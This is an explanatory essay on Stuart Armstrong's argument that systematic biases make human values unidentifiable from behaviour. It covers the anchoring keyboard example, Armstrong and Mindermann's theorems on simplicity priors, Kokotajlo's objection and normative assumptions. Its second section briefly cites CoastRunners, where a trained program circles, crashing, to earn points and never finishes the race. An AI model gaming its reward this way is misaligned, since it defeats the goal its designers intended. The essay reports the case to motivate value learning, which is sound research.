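# Stuart Armstrong's argument that systematic bias, unlike noise, makes human values unidentifiable

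## The argument and its example: what a keyboard is worth to a biased buyer

In October 2017 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that behaviour alone cannot show what a person values, because people make systematic errors, or biases. Random error is a lesser problem because it averages out over many observations. Bias does not, and for any bias there is some odd preference that would produce exactly the same behaviour. In statistical terms, Armstrong claimed that human values are *unidentifiable*, meaning that no amount of behavioural data can determine them, because rival hypotheses predict the same data. He was thinking of artificial intelligence researchers' hope that machines could learn what people want by watching them.

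### Values, planners and behaviour

Engineers often give a learning system a score to maximise, and sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a trained program never finished the course because crashing round in circles earned more points. One way to avoid this problem is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the machine infers the score from what people do. Imitation is simpler, but an imitator can at best equal the people it copies, and it has little to go on in situations nobody has demonstrated. A machine that correctly inferred people's aims could achieve them more reliably than people do themselves. To do so, it has to distinguish the actions that serve those aims from the mistakes.

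In Armstrong's framework, a *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in every situation. A *reward function*, written R, is a numerical statement of what the agent values. The *planner*, written p, is the rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A chess master and a beginner who both want to win have the same R but very different p. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is one way to split behaviour into rationality and values, and it is *compatible* with a policy if p applied to R gives that policy. The observer sees the policy at best, and has to infer both p and R from it.

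To make inferring values from choices tractable, researchers usually assume that people are rational apart from *noise*, meaning random error. In the common version, a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Someone who picks tea three times as often as coffee then values tea more by ln 3, or about 1.1 units, so even the "wrong" choices help show how strong the preference is. *Bias* is error that depends on the situation in a regular way. An observer who assumes that all error is noise will mistake a recurring bias for a preference.

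When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists often favour the simplest. A *simplicity prior* formalises this habit by giving simpler hypotheses higher probability before any data come in. Armstrong measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. In the standard form of the prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability.

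### The keyboard

Armstrong had first raised the subject on 13 October 2017 in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Its toy agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and from then on presses another. The switch might be brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, a release from annoying social obligations, or a change in what gives the agent pleasure. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases. Some readers were unimpressed, and one, commenting on a second copy of the post, asked what values a retractable pen has. Armstrong also gave a short proof, discussed in the next section, that preferring simple explanations would not settle which interpretation is right.

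On 31 October Armstrong answered the doubters. He granted that sceptical arguments of this family, from Descartes's demon to Boltzmann brains, generally do not matter in practice. He thought human values were an exception, because anyone building a machine to act on them has to get them right and simplicity does not rule out the wrong answers. He then considered the natural solution of treating people as rational plus a bit of noise, and agreed that this would make things simple if people were like that. A particular run of random errors has no short description, but the rule "add a draw from a bell curve" does, so an observer can allow for noise with little added complexity. He objected that biases have too much structure for this, and gave the example of anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on a later estimate.

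His simplified buyer values a cordless keyboard at $25. Asked cold, the buyer offers $25 plus noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of $5. If somebody first asks for the last two digits of the buyer's social security number, s, the offer becomes

3/4($25) + 1/4(s) + noise.

A buyer whose digits are 10 now offers about $21.25, and one whose digits are 90 offers about $41.25. Armstrong considers two reward functions that might explain these offers. Under R₀, the keyboard is worth $25, whatever number the buyer has heard. Under R₁, it is worth 3/4($25) + 1/4(s), so the buyer really does get more out of a keyboard after hearing a high number. He combines each reward function with four planners, which makes eight pairs. Planner p₀ is rational, p₁ is rational with noise, p₂ is rational except for the anchoring bias, and p₃ has both the bias and the noise.

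| Planner | With R₀ (always worth $25) | With R₁ (worth depends on s) |
|---|---|---|
| p₀: rational | Exactly $25. Refuted at once | Exactly $18.75 + s/4. Refuted at once |
| p₁: rational, noisy | About $25. Loses 2.6 bits per answer | About $18.75 + s/4. Survives |
| p₂: anchored | Exactly $18.75 + s/4. Refuted at once | Exactly $14.06 + 0.44s. Refuted at once |
| p₃: anchored, noisy | About $18.75 + s/4. Survives | About $14.06 + 0.44s. Loses 1.5 bits per answer |

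The noiseless planners p₀ and p₂ fail immediately, because offers vary even among buyers who heard the same number. A simplicity prior initially favours the unbiased noisy buyer (p₁, R₀), the simplest remaining pair, but the average offer counts against it. Armstrong rounds the average s to 50, so the average offer settles at 3/4($25) + 1/4($50) = $31.25. Under (p₁, R₀), the average of a hundred offers should fall within a dollar or so of $25, about six dollars lower.

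Suppose s is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, and the noise is held at $5. The centre of the true offers then differs from $25 by (s − 25)/4, and the mean square of that gap is about 89.6. Dividing by twice the variance of the noise, which is 50, gives an average loss of 1.79 natural-log units of likelihood per answer, or 2.6 bits. Each answer thus makes the unbiased pair about six times less probable relative to a pair that contains the right formula. After ten answers, the factor is typically some 60 million. If the unbiased pair starts with a 100-bit advantage in simplicity, which is large, about 39 answers cancel it. Letting the noise grow to fit the offers better slows the loss to 1.1 bits per answer but does not stop it. The pair (p₃, R₁), which counts the number twice, once as a taste and once as a bias, also loses likelihood, at 1.5 bits per answer.

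Two pairs are left. In (p₃, R₀), which Armstrong built the example to make true, a biased buyer has a plain reward. In (p₁, R₁), a buyer who is rational apart from noise has a strange reward. For every value of s, both pairs predict a normal distribution centred on $18.75 + s/4 with a standard deviation of $5. Any offer is equally likely under either, so even a million answers would leave their relative probability unchanged. Simplicity does not separate them either, because the formula with the 3/4 and the 1/4 must be written into either the planner or the reward, and it takes about as many bits in both places. An observer who insists that people are rational plus noise will become very confident in R₁, which is the wrong reward.

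The difference between a bias and a strange taste matters to someone who acts for the buyer, though not to someone who only wants to forecast offers. Suppose the buyer has heard 90 and a shopping assistant can get the keyboard for $30. If the buyer is biased, the keyboard is worth $25 and the assistant should refuse, since buying would lose $5. If the buyer has the strange taste, the keyboard is worth $41.25, and refusing would forgo a gain of $11.25. An assistant that maximises expected value will buy whenever it gives the strange taste a probability above roughly 31 per cent. That probability comes entirely from the assistant's prior assumptions, because no record of past offers can change it.

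One could try to break the tie by penalizing complexity more heavily in either the planner or the reward. Armstrong considers a heavier penalty on complex planners, and objects that people have genuinely complex preferences, in cooking and music for example. His objection is sound, but it fits a heavier penalty on complex rewards better. In the keyboard case, the biased planner is the more complicated one, so an extra penalty on planners wrongly selects the strange taste. An extra penalty on rewards correctly selects the plain $25, but it would also treat complex preferences in cooking and music as biases. A diner who wants lemon on fish but never on beef, and sugar in tea but not in coffee, would be interpreted as having one simple liking for food and an elaborate set of mistakes.

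A reader made roughly this proposal under a later repost of Armstrong's argument, suggesting that each pair be scored by how well it predicts behaviour, with a heavy penalty for complex rewards and a light one for complex planners. Armstrong had already told the same reader that he wanted to see any such constraints written out before trusting them, and that he expected them to get trickier as they became more explicit. An unequal penalty in either direction is a problem because it relies on a guess about where the complexity in human behaviour lies. Nearly everyone would guess the planner for keyboards and social security numbers and the reward for music, but neither guess comes from the observed offers or listening habits.

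### Anchoring in real buyers

The example is based on an experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They showed six products, including a cordless keyboard, to 55 MBA students in the first meeting of a market research course. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then wrote down the most they would pay. The purchases could be real. A random device decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count. If the maximum counted, the student bought the product only if a randomly drawn price was below that maximum, and paid the drawn price. Students therefore could not gain by overstating or understating the most they would pay.

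Students whose social security numbers were in the lowest fifth would pay $16.09 on average for the keyboard, and those in the highest fifth would pay $55.64. All six products showed the effect, but the correlation between number and price was strongest for the keyboard, at 0.52. The students still ranked the products in a similar order, and more than 95 per cent of them put the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

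Ariely and colleagues thought the students probably had no definite price for the keyboard, only a range of acceptable ones, and that the number determined where in the range they landed. This is a third reading, beside Armstrong's two. The experiment leaves room for it because every student considered a number before pricing the keyboard. The $25 in Armstrong's example is his own stipulation, and his imagined series of repeated trials is also an idealisation. Each student supplied only one number, and according to *Coherent Arbitrariness*, a person's first answer persists and shapes later ones, so giving the same person new numbers would not produce independent offers.

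Later attempts to reproduce the result have been mixed. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran a similar procedure with undergraduates in a UCLA laboratory, using computer-generated random numbers, and found no effect on what people would pay for any of six products. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), Yoon, Fong and Dimoka varied three features that might explain the discrepancy: whether the number came from a social security card or a shuffled deck, whether the buyers were a class or recruits to a laboratory, and whether they thought they were in a lesson or an experiment. None of these made a detectable difference, and anchoring appeared throughout, though it was mostly weaker than in 2003.

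| Keyboard offers | Buyers | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's formula | none | $21.13 | $41.13 | 1.95 |
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.46 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | $30.70 | $28.31 | 0.92 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first study | 116 | $36.66 | $48.48 | 1.32 |
| Yoon and colleagues, second study | 82 | $27.35 | $55.19 | 2.02 |

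Yoon and colleagues pooled their own data with earlier studies and estimated that, across all the products, each extra dollar in the number raised the offer by 23 cents. This is very close to the weight of one quarter that Armstrong had invented two years earlier.

Wider reviews also find an anchoring effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports and stronger when the anchor was not a random number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from judgments of all kinds, reports a large effect overall, but reduced or null effects when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake. Li and colleagues, however, found no discernible influence of money. The social security experiment used random numbers and real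 purchases, so it is probably a poor guide to how strong anchoring is elsewhere.

For Armstrong's argument, the size of the effect matters mainly because it determines how fast the unbiased model fails. If the number had a weight of one tenth instead of one quarter, that model would lose about 0.4 bits per answer instead of 2.6. With Armstrong's weight of one quarter but noise of $25, which is closer to the spread among real students, it would lose only a tenth of a bit per answer, and a 100-bit head start would last for nearly a thousand answers. The tie between the biased buyer and the buyer with the strange taste holds at any weight other than zero. If there were no anchoring on random numbers at all, the example could use some other systematic mistake.

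### What the noise assumption takes for granted

Armstrong's claim that noise, unlike bias, is manageable depends on what the observer knows about the noise. In the keyboard example, the observer knows that it has a mean of zero and a bell shape. Without that knowledge, the observer couldn't tell whether buyers whose offers scatter around $25 value the keyboard at $25, or value it at $30 and habitually bid $5 low.

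Choices between two options have the same weakness. Suppose B is worth $1 more than A to some person, who misjudges the difference. Six times in ten the person overvalues A relative to B by $2, and four times in ten undervalues it by $3. The errors average zero, yet the person picks A 60 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed symmetric errors would conclude that the person prefers A.

Economists have long known that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about how the noise is distributed, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state in *Time will tell*. Choice data can't test those assumptions separately, they note, because any test of the noise is also a test of the preferences. They address the problem by also using data on how long people take to decide.

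"Rational plus noise" makes values easy to learn because it assumes much of the answer, namely that people aim at what they value and err in a known way. Noise still requires far fewer assumptions than bias, since one short rule about random error can cover every choice a person makes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that to model anchoring alone, an observer must specify how strong the bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, which people are more susceptible, and how far it moves an individual as opposed to the average of a sample. By their count there are hundreds of other biases, and each would need the same treatment.

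## The formal result: why simplicity does not pick out the right values

The keyboard example ends in a tie between two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, showed that any behaviour has far more than two explanations, and that some of the worst are very simple. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action, so further observation can't add anything.

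### Every reward function fits

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. A lifetime spent avoiding pain is therefore compatible with a reward function that counts pain as the only good, given a perverse enough planner. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce the policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. Observing behaviour therefore rules out only the planners that can't produce it, and doesn't rule out any reward function.

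Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of a milder ambiguity, which remains even when the observer knows the planner. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, one can replace a reward R(s, a), for taking action a in state s, with

R(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, E is an expected value, β is the discount on future rewards and h is any function that gives each state a number. In effect, the agent receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. The bonuses and repayments cancel, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the starting point, so the best policy stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a theorem that no amount of data from a single environment removes this freedom. An assistant in that environment can live with it, since every reward function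 in the family recommends the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann add that watching an optimal agent in enough different environments would remove it. Their own ambiguity comes from not knowing how rational the agent is, and it survives in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by *regret*, which is how much less value a policy achieves under a given reward function than the best policy for that function. They borrow a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues. It shows that for any policy a machine adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

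The proof uses the reward function R with the widest gap between the value M of the best policy and the value m of the worst. That gap, M − m, is the largest possible regret. If the machine's policy earns v under R, its regret is M − v. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, with value −m, while the machine earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. For example, an assistant that has to buy or refuse a single item, with 1 point for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, risks a regret of 2 whichever it picks. Tossing a coin gives it an expected regret of 1 in either case, which is the lowest it can guarantee.

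A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought this part had little novelty and advised them to emphasize simplicity more. That seems right, because the bound concerns the worst reward function, which may be very silly, and a simplicity prior is the usual tool for ruling out silly hypotheses.

### Three trivial explanations

A noiseless version of the keyboard buyer faces a price of $30, buys after hearing 90 and refuses after hearing 10. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate pairs* that trivially reproduce any such behaviour.

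The *indifferent* pair combines a planner that always returns the buyer's policy with a reward function that is zero everywhere, so the buyer acts this way without wanting anything. The *greedy* pair combines a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function, R_π, that gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. In this case, the buyer wants only to buy after 90 and refuse after 10. The *anti-greedy* pair negates both parts of the greedy pair, so the reward function gives −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

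The same double negation gives an equivalent pair for any planner p and reward R. If −p is the planner that responds to R as p responds to −R, then (−p, −R) yields the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. All six pairs below predict the same purchases.

| Planner and reward function | Reward for buying minus reward for refusing, after 90 | The same, after 10 | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
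|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored; keyboard worth $25 | −5 | −5 | Refuse both times |
| Rational; worth depends on the number | +11.25 | −8.75 | Copy the buyer |
| Indifferent; zero reward | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy; reward for following the policy | +1 | −1 | Copy the buyer |
| Anti-greedy; penalty for following the policy | −1 | +1 | Reverse the buyer's choices |
| Anchored pair with both signs flipped | +5 | +5 | Buy both times |

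### How far a simplicity prior can help

Armstrong wrote in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that he had at first expected Kolmogorov complexity to separate the sensible pairs from the degenerate ones. It doesn't, because a short program can turn a sensible pair into a degenerate one. For example, to get the indifferent pair, the program applies the planner p to the reward function R, stores the resulting policy, and outputs a planner that always returns that policy, along with a reward function that is zero everywhere.

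The length of the shortest program for a pair depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 outputs the sensible pair, which would make that pair the simplest by design. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages that can express a few basic operations in short code: applying a planner to a reward function, building the indifferent planner or R_π from a policy, attaching a zero reward or a greedy planner, and flipping the signs of both planner and reward. Chains of these operations convert any compatible pair into each of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own negation. A language is *c-reasonable* if no such conversion lengthens the shortest program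 by more than c bits.

By Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair compatible with the policy, because converting that pair into any of them adds at most c bits. By Proposition 8, the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) also differ by at most c bits.

These results get weaker as c gets larger. If c is 20, a degenerate pair might have a millionth of the prior probability of the simplest pair, and if c is 100, about one in 10³⁰. Armstrong and Mindermann give no number, and ask only for a c "that we feel is intuitively low enough". The reviewer who doubted the novelty of the regret bound had the same worry about the constant in the submitted version, and wanted an upper limit on it. In an ordinary programming language, each conversion takes a line or two, which is tiny compared with a program for all of a person's behaviour but could still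 amount to dozens of bits.

In his introduction to a 2018 repost of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah also noted that the proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity. He took it only as suggestive about *regularization*, the penalties that machine-learning engineers use to keep models simple.

Simplicity still does not pick out the right values when it is measured by running time as well as program length. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so it takes no longer to run than the policy does. The greedy planner is slower because it checks every available action against the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann remove the delay by letting the planner read the reward function's code. If the code is just a wrapper around a policy, the planner runs that policy once and returns its output.

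Some people suggested that the planner and the reward function should have comparable complexity. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, because in each pair either the planner or the reward function is trivial. But it still allows mixtures, such as a buyer who is indifferent after even numbers and greedy after odd ones.

### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

Nothing so far shows that the sensible pair, the one people would endorse, is longer than the degenerate ones. It might even be the simplest pair, with the degenerate pairs up to c bits longer. Armstrong argued in November 2017 that the sensible pair is longer, and the paper states this as Conjecture 9, that the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann do not claim a proof. They think that anyone who could define "reasonable" precisely enough to prove the conjecture would nearly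 have solved the original problem.

Their main argument is that the sensible pair should need a longer program because it contains more information. From the sensible pair, one can calculate how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one in every situation, which amounts to a great deal of information about bias. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply no shortfall anywhere, and the anti-greedy pair implies the same shortfall at every step.

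They also argue that the policy alone doesn't determine these facts, because people who judge the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. They cite Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found disagreement about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice, and some of their participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A particular split into planner and reward would therefore contain information about whoever made it as well as about the person who acted. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of inferring values from behaviour and haven't found one.

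The reviewer who had worried about the constant called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply, the reviewer raised the paper's score.

### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that none of this showed Occam's razor to be insufficient. He proposed a rival to Conjecture 9, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which says that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the buyer's behaviour starts from a value of $25 and pulls it towards the last number heard. The indifferent pair must then contain that program plus a wrapper, which would make it slightly longer than the sensible pair, so a search that tried short programs first would find the sensible pair first. Proposition 7 is consistent with this.

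He then answered the three arguments for the conjecture. The sensible pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the question is whether there is a shorter way to generate the same behaviour. The pair does contain information that the policy lacks, but every method of generating something, including the shortest, contains information that its output lacks. The long failure to find a simple method proves little, since physics is also still incomplete.

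Kokotajlo's main comparison was with physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. One could instead assume empty initial conditions and a law that this exact history happens, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both are easy to construct from the true theory, just as the degenerate pairs are easy to construct from the sensible one. The true theory is also complicated, and nobody has yet found all of it. Kokotajlo thought that if Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning were good, it would also show that Occam's razor fails in physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

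Armstrong agreed that the claim that degenerate pairs are simple had much stronger formal support than the claim that a sensible pair is complicated. He defended the second claim with an analogy. Two files, both compressed as far as possible, unpack to the same picture, but the second file also contains another large, detailed picture. If the extra picture is at least partly independent of the shared one, the second file has to be bigger. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the extra one for the facts about bias.

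Kokotajlo correctly replied that this begs the question. If the shortest program for the policy works by applying the sensible planner to the sensible reward function, the facts about bias are not independent of that program, because one can read them from its parts. The second file then need not be much bigger than the first. Armstrong conceded that a simple way to derive the bias from the policy might exist, but said that someone would have to show it and that the failure to find one so far is evidence against it.

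At a fixed price of $30, the keyboard buyer's whole policy is "buy if the number is above 45". This rule mentions neither anchoring nor $25, and it's shorter than the sensible pair, consistent with Conjecture 9. But for a buyer who faces every possible price, the policy becomes "buy if the price is below $18.75 + s/4", where s is the number heard. The sensible pair needs only the value $25 and the weight 1/4 to produce that formula, so it adds little or no complexity. A broader record of behaviour can make the sensible pair simpler relative to its rivals, which is how Occam's razor usually helps.

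Conjecture 9 is probably still true of people, though for a reason other than the three in the paper. Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires the shortest program for a human being to contain a recognisable planner and a recognisable reward function. Kokotajlo didn't believe this. He expected better theories of the brain to divide it into many components, with arguments about which ones count as what the person wants. If so, a program that outputs a sensible pair has to simulate the brain and then extract values from it, and nobody knows how many extra bits the extraction would take.

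Armstrong's further reply is weaker than it looks. He granted that two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but said that other pairs almost as bad would take their place, and that excluding all of those would amount to writing out the sensible pair by hand. A reader of the reposted *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* objected that one observation can rule out whole classes of reward functions. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich and had not stabbed himself, which he thought was enough to rule out any reward function that preferred the stabbing. Armstrong answered that many of the remaining reward functions would still be simpler than the right one. But this answer assumes Conjecture 9 again. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, the near-copies would all be longer than the original.

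Armstrong was more convincing on physics itself. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* he imagined a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence will change the relative probability of the two theories, but this doesn't matter, because an engineer could use either one. Two accounts of a person's values can also agree on every prediction, yet a machine that acted on one might do great harm by the standards of the other.

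Kokotajlo had anticipated part of this. Physicists also ask what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, and a bad split between laws and initial conditions would give absurd answers. However, a policy already covers every hypothetical situation. The equivalent in physics would be a complete list of what follows from every possible starting point. With that list, someone could look up what would have happened after the codes were posted without knowing any laws, but they still couldn't look up what a person wanted in that person's complete policy.

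### The sign flip and the keyboard tie

Kokotajlo extended the physics argument to Proposition 8. Adding two cancelling negations to any theory produces an equivalent but longer one, and scientists prefer the original because it is shorter. Perhaps (−p, −R) is likewise just (p, R) with superfluous negations. If the negations add ten bits, the sensible pair (p, R) starts out about a thousand times more probable than (−p, −R), and data will never change that ratio.

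A machine that maximises expected value would need a much smaller advantage. Giving R a weight of 60 per cent and −R a weight of 40 per cent leads to the same choices as being certain of R, because the expected reward is 0.2R, which ranks the options in the same order. At exactly 50 per cent each, every option has an expected value of zero and the machine has no basis for choosing. Its choices therefore depend on whether the minus signs make the wrong pair longer, and they don't necessarily do so. "Maximise benefit" and "minimise harm" are about equally long, and engineers often write route planners that store penalties and pick the lowest. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour had that form, an observer who mistook the stored quantity for the reward function would conclude that the person wants harm and is very bad at achieving it.

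A reader called Veedrac raised a different objection, which Armstrong discusses in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Veedrac argued that even if simplicity can't separate two mathematical functions, it might still separate a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong answered that a person's preferences are an interpretation rather than a fact about that person, and that they feel like a fact because evolution gave people similar machinery for empathising with one another. Veedrac found this hard to believe, since people really do like some experiences and dislike others. Whoever is right, Veedrac's objection relies on evidence about feelings and mental states. An observer who can use such evidence has more to go on than behaviour and a preference for short programs.

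Kokotajlo's defence of Occam's razor is even less able to break the keyboard tie. He argues that a twisted theory is built from the original and so must be longer, but neither the strange-taste account of the buyer nor the biased one is a twisted version of the other. Each contains the same formula once, the first in the reward function and the second in the planner. Watching the buyer price other goods wouldn't obviously help. A planner can contain a single anchoring rule for keyboards, trackballs and wine, but a reward function can just as easily contain a single rule that everything is worth three quarters of its base value plus a quarter of the last number heard.

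A difference of a bit or two might remain, and its direction would depend on the programming language. Two extra bits for the strange taste would lower its probability from 50 to 20 per cent, enough to stop the shopping assistant from buying the keyboard at $30.

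## Extra assumptions that separate a bias from a preference

People easily tell the biased keyboard buyer from the one with the strange taste, even though neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations is enough to distinguish them. Armstrong notes in *Three anchorings* that almost everyone calls anchoring a bias, and that nobody argues that people value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. The impossibility proof applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about each other that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

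The extra assumptions are called *normative assumptions*. Each one favours some planner-reward pair over another that predicts the same behaviour. An observer can build the assumption into the prior or apply it as an extra update after each observation, and Armstrong treats the two as equivalent. If an assumption favoured the explanation that the buyer is biased strongly enough, the shopping assistant would not buy the keyboard at $30, and the buyer's response to later offers could not confirm or overturn the assumption.

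An observer can't avoid making some assumption of this kind. To calculate how likely a policy is under a given reward function, the observer has to average over the planners the person might have, weighting each by its prior probability. The observer can't get those weights from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of what is implies what ought to be without a further premise.

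Armstrong went further and said that normative assumptions partly *define* a person's values. No observation could show such an assumption to be correct, so he thought the right question was whether people themselves judge that it gives a good definition. A reader objected that this takes moral anti-realism for granted, and that someone who believes in objective facts about value could use the same assumptions to discover those facts. The disagreement makes little practical difference at first, because the realist also needs a premise that the data can't supply. But when plausible assumptions conflict, a realist will think that at least one of them is false, while on Armstrong's view somebody has to choose between them.

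### What regret can settle

Armstrong's first candidate was the assumption that feelings and expressions of regret, in the everyday sense, carry true information about reward. In his example, a person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword but "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the iPhone.

Armstrong gives the reward function four weights. The weight α is the extra reward for getting the sword instead of the iPhone. The weight β is the reward for saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" after either gift, with γ added if the gift was the sword and δ added if it was the iPhone. He considers only two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational, which always takes the worst available action. A rational person who says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone must have β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0.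 For an anti-rational person who says the same things, both inequalities are reversed.

Neither condition involves α. The gift was picked at random, and without a further assumption the two sentences are only sounds that may be rewarding to make. The regret assumption makes α positive, which means this person prefers the sword.

It doesn't show that the person is rational. With β at zero, the speaker might be rational, with γ = 1 and δ = −1, and enjoy telling the truth. But the speaker might instead be anti-rational, with γ = −1 and δ = 1. That person also wants the sword, but would like to lie about it and always fails to.

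To deal with the failed liar, Armstrong lets the person act to change the odds of getting the sword. Suppose the person tries to get it. A fully anti-rational person who wanted the sword would have tried to avoid it, which rules out that explanation. The remaining alternative is someone rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech. This planner is more complicated, so a simplicity prior makes it less likely, especially if the pattern holds across many variants of the experiment. The sign flip that earlier kept a simplicity prior from settling the question no longer works, because flipping the reward function would make α negative.

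Expressions of regret aren't always sincere. The person may be speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed over the present, or may not be talking about that gift at all. The assumption therefore needs a list of the contexts in which it holds, but an observer can't distinguish a long list of exceptions from odd preferences. Armstrong suggested asking people when regret is likely to be genuine and assuming that those answers are correct, or looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body. He also warned that a machine with only this assumption might just minimise regret. A reader pointed out that someone who regretted every choice would reveal nothing by it.

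Suppose the keyboard buyer pays $41 after hearing the number 90, and the next day calls the purchase foolish. If the buyer has heard the number 10 in the meantime, this regret is also accurate under the strange taste, because the keyboard is now worth only $21.25 to them. To conclude from the regret that the buyer was biased, the observer must also assume that the later judgement applies to the earlier moment.

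### What people treat as irrelevant

*Three anchorings* compares three pairs of situations in which one detail changes the price of chocolates. In the first pair, the buyer has heard a low or a high number. In the second, the seller is polite or very rude. In the third, the chocolates are delicious or disgusting. Armstrong ran no experiment, but he expected nearly everyone to call the first difference a bias and the third a preference, and he expected people to disagree about the second.

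In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong varies the example of the rude seller. The seller insults or compliments the buyer, and in another version the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call it perfectly rational to pay less after a public insult, and he places the private insult somewhere between that and anchoring. The formula for the price has the same form in all of these cases, so it can't be what makes one of them a bias.

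Armstrong concludes that rationality is mainly a theory of what shouldn't matter. Logic requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, but it doesn't determine when two situations count as the same. Nobody thinks Armstrong irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because time of day is allowed to matter. Textbooks often prove irrationality with *money pumps*, series of trades that leave an inconsistent person steadily poorer. A reader applied Armstrong's idea to these, arguing that someone who enjoyed the trades would just be paying for entertainment.

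Armstrong explains where people draw the line by the stories they tell about themselves, which contain a few rich emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than many small, isolated wants. An insult fits into such a story, unlike a random number. He admitted that this was vague and that other people and cultures would resolve the unclear cases differently. His account still explains why people agree strongly about anchoring but much less about the rude seller.

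### Looking inside the agent

In February 2019 Armstrong built a small model of one of these intuitions. An agent watches a film clip and then says what it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one scenario, a character in the film spins a wheel that gives a price of £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The agent offers £1 if the price was low or the bar was plain, and £3 if the price was high or the bar had nuts.

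The agent has two parts, a *modeller* and an *assessor*, and both see the film. The modeller works out which variables matter and sends them to the assessor, which returns a price. In the human-like version, the modeller passes on the presence of nuts but not the number on the wheel. The number still affects the price, because the assessor has seen the film too.

Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that a variable the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to the agent's reward function. Under this assumption, the wheel's influence is a bias and the liking for nuts is probably a preference. He also describes a second agent that makes the same offers but whose internal wiring is reversed.

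| What the film shows | Offers by both agents | Human-like agent | Rewired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel gives £0.01 or £100 | £1 or £3 | Number not passed on: bias | Number passed on: preference |
| Bar is plain or has nuts | £1 or £3 | Nuts passed on: preference | Nuts not passed on: bias |

Armstrong accepted the reversed verdict for the rewired agent, though he wouldn't call such an agent human. He also accepted the implication that some versions of functionalism are false, since two agents with identical behaviour could have different values. Functionalism is the view that what matters about a mind is what its states do, not how it is built.

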